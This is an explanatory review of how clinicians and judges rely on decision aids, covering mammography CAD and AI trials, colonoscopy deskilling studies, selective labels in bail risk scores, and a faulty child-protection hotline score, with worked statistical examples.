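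Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD for harder cases. But they cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report a visible abnormality if CAD had not marked it. Some readers may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance.

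The CAD marks deserved little trust. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic estimate, for every thousand women CAD would reveal one extra cancer and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist had to dismiss nearly all the marks to do her job properly, and she could easily have fallen into the habit of dismissing the useful one too.

### Why the readers could not tell

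A year after Fenton and colleagues' paper, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) still argued in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that CAD would become increasingly important. By 2012, radiologists were using CAD for 83% of screening mammograms in the registries that Lehman and colleagues studied, and nationally it cost over $400 million a year.

A radiologist could not have determined from her own work whether CAD helped her detect more cancers. Suppose she reads 2,000 mammograms a year, of which ten show cancer. If CAD raised her sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.0%, she would need to read about 1,770 cancers with it and 1,770 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That would take 177 years with CAD and another 177 without it, even if someone told her about every cancer she missed. In Lehman and colleagues' data, 136 of the 271 radiologists read no mammograms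 linked to a cancer.

She could detect a fall in specificity much sooner. To notice a fall from 90.2% to 87.2%, she would need only about 1,740 healthy women each way, or less than two years in all. But extra false alarms can seem necessary for finding more cancers, and she had no way to check whether she was finding more. She would probably also remember the times a mark drew her attention to a cancer, without knowing how many of those cancers she would have found anyway.

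### What the Swedish trial found

The verdict on CAD does not apply to current screening software, which learns from large collections of images and is used for a different job. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

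In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for those without it, and had 44% less to read. These results did not show whether radiologists in the AI group who read alone were missing cancers because a low AI score had reassured them. Such over-reliance would show up later as interval cancers.

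*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it. This is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

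Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) with AI. It rose mostly because radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per thousand women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per thousand. Some of the extra cancers beyond that 0.2 would presumably have been found in later screening rounds, and others might never have harmed anyone.

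*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were invasive but small and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but a cancer that would never have caused harm is also likely to be small. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received a diagnosis they didn't need.

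A radiologist could not have learned any of this from her own cases. If she read 5,000 mammograms a year, the difference in interval cancers would be about one case, which might be diagnosed two years later. The researchers needed almost five years from the first screening to the final result. By then, many Swedish regions had begun using AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

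The software also changes during this time. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only about 45% of interval cancers, the same as before. A radiologist who saw the new scores agree more often with her own findings might trust a low score more, even though the newer version was no better at flagging the cancers that she and her colleagues tended to miss.

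Bad experiences with old software could have the opposite effect. A senior radiologist who advised on *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* thought that many colleagues might distrust AI because CAD, an older and different aid, had disappointed them.

### Wrong suggestions for novices and experts

MASAI compared two ways of organising screening, so its results do not show how individual radiologists respond to bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists of varying experience, in an experiment that Sánchez reviews. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly normal to highly suspicious. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

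| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. But nobody rated the same mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop the bad advice caused. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate correctly regardless of the suggestion.

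The radiologists also rejected good advice. Someone who accepted all 40 of the AI system's suggestions would have been right 70% of the time. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%. So the inexperienced group would have done better by accepting every suggestion, and the very experienced group did only slightly better than that.

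A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) on 20 scans. On scans where the AI system had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time with or without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, but the study supports the idea that experience protects readers from being misled by false alarms.

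### Colonoscopy without the software

If experience protects doctors from bad advice, it matters whether working with AI erodes that experience. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the live video. In one randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the software raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. As in mammography, feedback is lopsided. A laboratory soon confirms whether a removed growth was an adenoma, but a growth the doctor misses may not cause harm for years, if at all.

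Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. During the later period, the doctors were also using AI for other patients, so one explanation is that they had come to depend on it.

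The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could have contributed to the result. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution. The doctors may have kept their skill but made less effort when the software was off. That would still harm patients, but it would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

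A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require laboratory confirmation.

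| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths with AI, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results before and after AI differed significantly.

Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking the software away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients, so this is not quite a failed replication of the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much.

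The trial could have missed a moderate loss as well. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. One of them found growths in 36.1% of 216 colonoscopies before AI and 28.5% of 260 afterwards. Even a drop this large could be due to chance, so she could not tell from these results whether she had become worse.

Other studies give evidence against a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, but the doctors gained experience over those years, which could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without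 it, but the study included only six doctors. Together, these results make a large and permanent loss seem unlikely, but they do not show whether doctors do worse without AI during the months when they use it regularly.

### Losing the means to check

Losing unaided skill would do more harm than the drop in doctors' unaided performance suggests, because they use the same skill to notice the software's mistakes. When the software misses a growth, the doctor can catch the error only by seeing the growth herself.

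Suppose the software finds 90% of growths, and a doctor working alone would find 80%, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 growths, they find 980 together, including 80 that she notices and the software misses. If her rate falls to 60%, they still find 960 together. The total has dropped by only 2%, which she would be unlikely to notice. But she now sees the software miss 60 growths instead of 80, so it seems to have improved even though it hasn't changed. She may then trust it more and look less carefully.

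The danger becomes clearer if the software gets worse. If a faulty update reduced its detection rate to 70%, the doctor with her original skill would catch 240 of its 300 misses, and the pair would find 940 growths. With her reduced skill, she would catch 180, and they would find 880. Assuming independent errors is probably optimistic, because some growths are hard for both to see. Doctors may also search less when they have help. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less far across the screen when they used the software.

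One way to preserve the human check on the software is to have people judge the image before they see the software's answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI result. The AI system was a third reader, and a high risk score sent the mammogram to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Radiologists who work this way keep practising and leave a record of what they would have decided alone. But it doesn't reduce the amount they have to read, whereas the arrangement in MASAI reduced it by 44%.

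Clinics could also ask doctors to work without the software at regular intervals and track the results, or plant test cases among real ones. One doctor's results would be too noisy to draw much from, but a hospital group could detect a general decline. The Polish centres could notice a possible problem only because their doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided.

Few researchers have followed the same users long enough to observe such changes. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) describes one exception, Riedl and Bogert's study of chess players, who improved or stagnated depending on how they used AI feedback. De Jong objects that long-term studies have mostly examined whether people rely on AI appropriately, without testing whether they can still do the work alone. In medicine, by contrast, the colonoscopy researchers measured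 unaided performance but not how often doctors accepted or dismissed the software's marks, so they can't say whether the doctors who relied on it most were the ones who got worse.

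## Risk scores in bail and child protection: decisions that hide the outcome

Many American courts give judges a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. The score predicts what defendants will do if released, so a judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial prevents anyone from checking the prediction. By contrast, a radiologist who wrongly dismisses a mark on a mammogram may eventually hear that the woman had cancer.

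Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A "label" is a known outcome, and only some cases have one. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the same problem in a 2018 study of bail. The problem also affects the people who build the scores, because past bail decisions remove some of the outcomes a score has to predict (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

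Suppose a score flags 200 defendants as high risk. The judge detains 150 and releases 50, and 10 of those released fail (they miss court or commit a new crime). The observed failure rate is 20%. If 70 of the detained defendants would also have failed, the true rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Judged by the observed rate, the score looks half as informative as it is. It may look even worse when flagged defendants are compared with unflagged ones. If 15% of the unflagged defendants fail, a flag seems to add 5 percentage points of risk, but it adds 25.

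The score looks bad here because the judge chose well. About 47% of the people she detained would have failed, compared with 20% of those she released. If she had picked people at random, about 40% of the released group would have failed, and she would have seen how good the score was. So the better a judge is at identifying which flagged people would fail, the more she will underrate the score.

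She could also overrate it. If only 10 of the 150 detained defendants would have failed, the true rate is 10%, half the rate she sees. From her own records, she can tell only that the true rate lies between 5%, if none of the detained would have failed, and 80%, if all of them would have.

### Borrowing outcomes from a more lenient judge

The simplest way to fill in the missing outcomes is to find released defendants with the same age, charge and record as the detained ones, and assume that the two groups would have behaved the same way. But a judge may have detained a defendant for an unrecorded reason, such as a threat the defendant made in court. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates may be badly biased if they ignore such information.

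Another approach uses differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases roughly at random, so that two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail, and the strict judge releases 600, of whom 84 fail. If the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge did, the 300 extra releases account for the 96 extra failures. So among the people the strict judge detained but the lenient judge would have released, about 32% would have failed if released.

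Researchers can also use the lenient judge's cases to test a score. They take her 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and imagine detaining the 300 with the highest scores. If 120 of those 300 failed, 60 of the remaining 600 did, compared with 84 of the 600 the strict judge released. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this method contraction and, according to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), used it to show that an algorithm could reduce reoffending more than some judges did.

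These estimates hold only if cases reach the judges in a way unrelated to risk and the judges affect outcomes only by releasing or detaining people, not, for example, by supervising them differently. The 32% estimate also requires that the strict judge never release anyone the lenient judge would detain. In the contraction test, the lenient judge has already detained 100 defendants, perhaps the most obviously dangerous, so the test compares the strict judge with a combination of the score and the lenient judge. This may make the score look better than it is.

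Neither method reveals anything about those 100 defendants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some kinds of defendant may never go free under any judge, for example because the law makes them ineligible for bail. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) says that every method of filling in missing outcomes relies on assumptions that nobody can verify. Still, a court can learn more from estimates based on differences between judges than any one judge could learn from her own cases.

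### Kentucky judges return to old habits

In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Megan Stevenson studied the effects in more than a million criminal cases. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), she reports that the law significantly changed how judges set bail, but that release before trial rose only slightly and the changes eroded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

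The Intercept (2020) reports her finding that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared.

Even the early changes fell far short of what the score recommended. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that release among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without requiring money, overruling the recommended default about two-thirds of the time.

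Selective labels offer one possible explanation. Suppose 100 people have low scores and 10% of them would fail if released, just as the score predicts. A judge who releases them all sees ten failures, some of which may harm someone and reach the newspapers. If the judge detains them all instead, 90 of the detentions are unnecessary, but the judge can't see that. Experience would then push judges towards detention even if the score was perfectly accurate. Unlike abandoning an aid after a few early errors, this could happen even if judges weighed every visible outcome properly.

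Stevenson's findings are consistent with this, since missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. But the findings don't show that judges reacted to those failures. Judges may never have been persuaded by the score and may have followed it only while the law was new.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. There too, judges seemed to use the risk score less over time. People with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges systematically departed from the score by treating young defendants leniently, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. In Kentucky, departures from the recommendations tended to make decisions harsher.

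Legal professionals don't necessarily resist algorithms from the start. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 people with experience in law enforcement or legal work. They expressed misgivings about algorithms, but when they forecast whether someone would reoffend, they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than that of their peers or an experienced judge. However, they made these forecasts in a survey and weren't accountable for anyone's release.

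### One score in two states

Two randomised trials have tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of violence. Each jurisdiction uses its own formula to turn these ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four Utah counties, researchers randomly decided whether the judge saw the score and recommendation.

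The latest published analysis for Wisconsin, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), uses interim data on 1,891 cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from Utah. The percentages below, calculated from the decisions reported in the two papers, show how often judges went against each kind of recommendation.

| Judge's decision | Score hidden | Score shown |
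|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin: cash bail when the formula recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Wisconsin: release when the formula recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Utah: cash bail when the formula recommended release | 80% | 72% |
| Utah: release when the formula recommended against it | 15% | 16% |

Here "release" means release without cash bail. Seeing the score raised judges' overall agreement with the recommendations by about six percentage points in both Wisconsin and Utah. But Wisconsin judges were mostly more lenient than the recommendations and Utah judges were much harsher, although the ratings were calculated the same way. The judges, defendants and local formulas differed, so the disagreements may have reflected local policy as much as distrust of the predictions.

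To find out whether the score improved decisions in Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who then failed, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved well if released without it. Nobody can observe the second kind, but randomisation makes it possible to compare the totals. Let N be the number of people in each group who would behave well if everyone was released. Then:

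errors = released people who fail + (N − released people who behave well)

Suppose defendants are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000, and judges see the risk score for only one group. Let N be the number in each group who would behave well if released, and count an error whenever a judge releases someone who fails or detains someone who would have behaved well. Without the score, judges release 740 people, of whom 160 fail and 580 behave well, so they make 160 + (N − 580) = N − 420 errors. With the score, they release 720, of whom 140 fail and 580 behave well, so they make N − 440 errors. Judges make 20 fewer errors with the score, whatever N is. The comparison relies on N being about the same in both groups, which random assignment ensures as long as defendants don't behave differently because they know the judge has seen a score.

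In the real data, the score did not significantly change the error rate. Following its recommendations automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed on their own, so judges prevented some errors by departing from them. The researchers conclude that judges did better than the score alone if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't settle which was better.

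The trial's final report also found modest changes in decisions but none in outcomes (summarised in Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released without cash bail when the court had the score and 58% when it didn't. Yet the share of all defendants who committed a new crime was 28% with the score and 27% without it.

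One explanation Griffin and colleagues suggest is that the score classified risk poorly. Defendants rated at high risk of missing court missed it only modestly more often than those rated at low risk. But the researchers could check this only for people who spent at least one day out of jail before their cases ended. If judges kept the most dangerous high scorers in jail throughout, the score would look less accurate than it was, as in the invented example.

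Their other explanation is that cash bail did little to deter people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would fail if released without cash bail but not if they had to pay it. If that is right, even a perfect score could hardly have improved outcomes by changing bail decisions, and judges could learn little about when to rely on the score by watching what happened after they changed a decision.

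Dane County ended the randomization before these results were available. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020, four years before the final report, the court would receive the score for all eligible defendants in custody.

Single cases could not have guided the county either. PBS Wisconsin reports that in 2018 a court commissioner followed the score's recommendation and released a man, a decision the commissioner called a "close call". Two months later, the man came to court without having committed a new crime, so the advice looked right, but a little more than two months after that, he broke his promise to the court.

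### Call workers with a faulty score

Workers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at recognising when a score was wrong. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving them scores from 1 to 20 that use administrative records to estimate the risk of later harm. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation if the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher.

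A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the score was introduced.

The workers did use the score. The overall share of referrals they sent for investigation stayed at about 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% among referrals whose correct score was high enough that closing them required a supervisor's approval. Workers sent 66% of cases for investigation when the screen showed a score that high, and 57% when the fault had produced it.

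The workers were better at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of referrals with a higher true score for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. This difference supports the workers' choices, but it reflects what social workers decided after visiting, and only in the cases that were investigated.

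The workers could do this without learning how earlier cases had turned out because they heard the call and could look up the family's records, which the score was supposed to summarise. The fault had often entered a zero where a family had a history, but the correct history was still in the database. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so they knew how to read the records.

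Checking the records protects people only against scores that use the wrong facts. If the score had used the right facts but given them the wrong weights, the workers would have found nothing wrong in the database. They would have needed data on outcomes, or someone else's analysis of it, to discover the mistake.

The workers may not have noticed the fault. A worker who hears an alarming call and finds a long family history might order an investigation whatever the score is. Among referrals whose correct score was in the highest category, workers ordered investigations about equally often whether the displayed score was high or low. This protected children from the fault, but it also suggests that the displayed score had little influence on the most serious cases. That is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71% after scores were introduced, unless having a score also changed how workers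 used the records.

De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't vary what the workers saw, so they can't show which source of information mattered most. They suspect an explanation of each score might have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from opening the records. They also wonder whether workers who have never done the job without the score would catch as many errors.

Judges may respond to faulty advice differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors sometimes produced the wrong recommendation. Judges tended to accept mistakenly low recommendations for violent offences, but to discount mistakenly high ones. They may have recognised some of the errors, but they may also have just preferred shorter sentences.

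### Disagreeing about the risk or about what matters

A judge can believe a risk score and still decide against it. The Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants is under-reliance if the only aim of sentencing is to prevent crime. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, because young people seem less to blame. A judge who follows that principle can accept that a 19-year-old has a high risk of reoffending and still give him a shorter sentence, and reoffending rates wouldn't show that she was wrong.

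A judge may also lack a good way to act on the score. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, reports a survey of Virginia judges. Strong majorities said that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account and that they lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A low score is of little use to a judge who has no treatment programme to send the person to. Other judges rejected the predictions themselves. One, who said "I also don't go to psychics," paid "very little attention" to them.

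An ordinary risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not how much bail would change this. Even a judge who cares only about preventing failures needs to know how much bail would help. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of failing if released without bail, and bail would reduce the risk to 10% for the first and 38% for the second. If the judge considers imposing bail a fifth as bad as a failure, she should impose it when it reduces the risk by more than 20 percentage points. She should therefore impose bail on the first defendant but not the second, although their scores are the same.

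Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would account for what happens under each possible decision. In their analysis of the Utah trial, the existing score's effect on the quality of judges' decisions depended on how much harm was assigned to imposing bail and to new crimes. Seeing the score made judges less likely to impose bail, so the results tended to favour showing it when bail was treated as very harmful. Two people who weighed these harms differently could accept every estimate in the study and still disagree about whether the score had helped.

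Recommendations also contain policy choices. Albright studied a period in Kentucky when the recommendations given to judges changed but the predictions did not, and found that the recommendations themselves affected bail decisions. A judge who follows a recommendation may be deferring to the people who decided how much risk the state should accept, and a judge who departs from it may be rejecting their choice rather than the prediction.

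Courts could separate these reasons by asking the judge to estimate the defendant's risk before she sees the score, and again when she makes her decision. If the score and her final estimate are both 40% but she releases him anyway, she disagrees about how much risk is acceptable. If her final estimate is 10%, she disagrees about how risky he is, and the court can later compare her estimates with the outcomes of the people she released. For the people she detained, the court would still need outcomes from defendants released by a more lenient judge.
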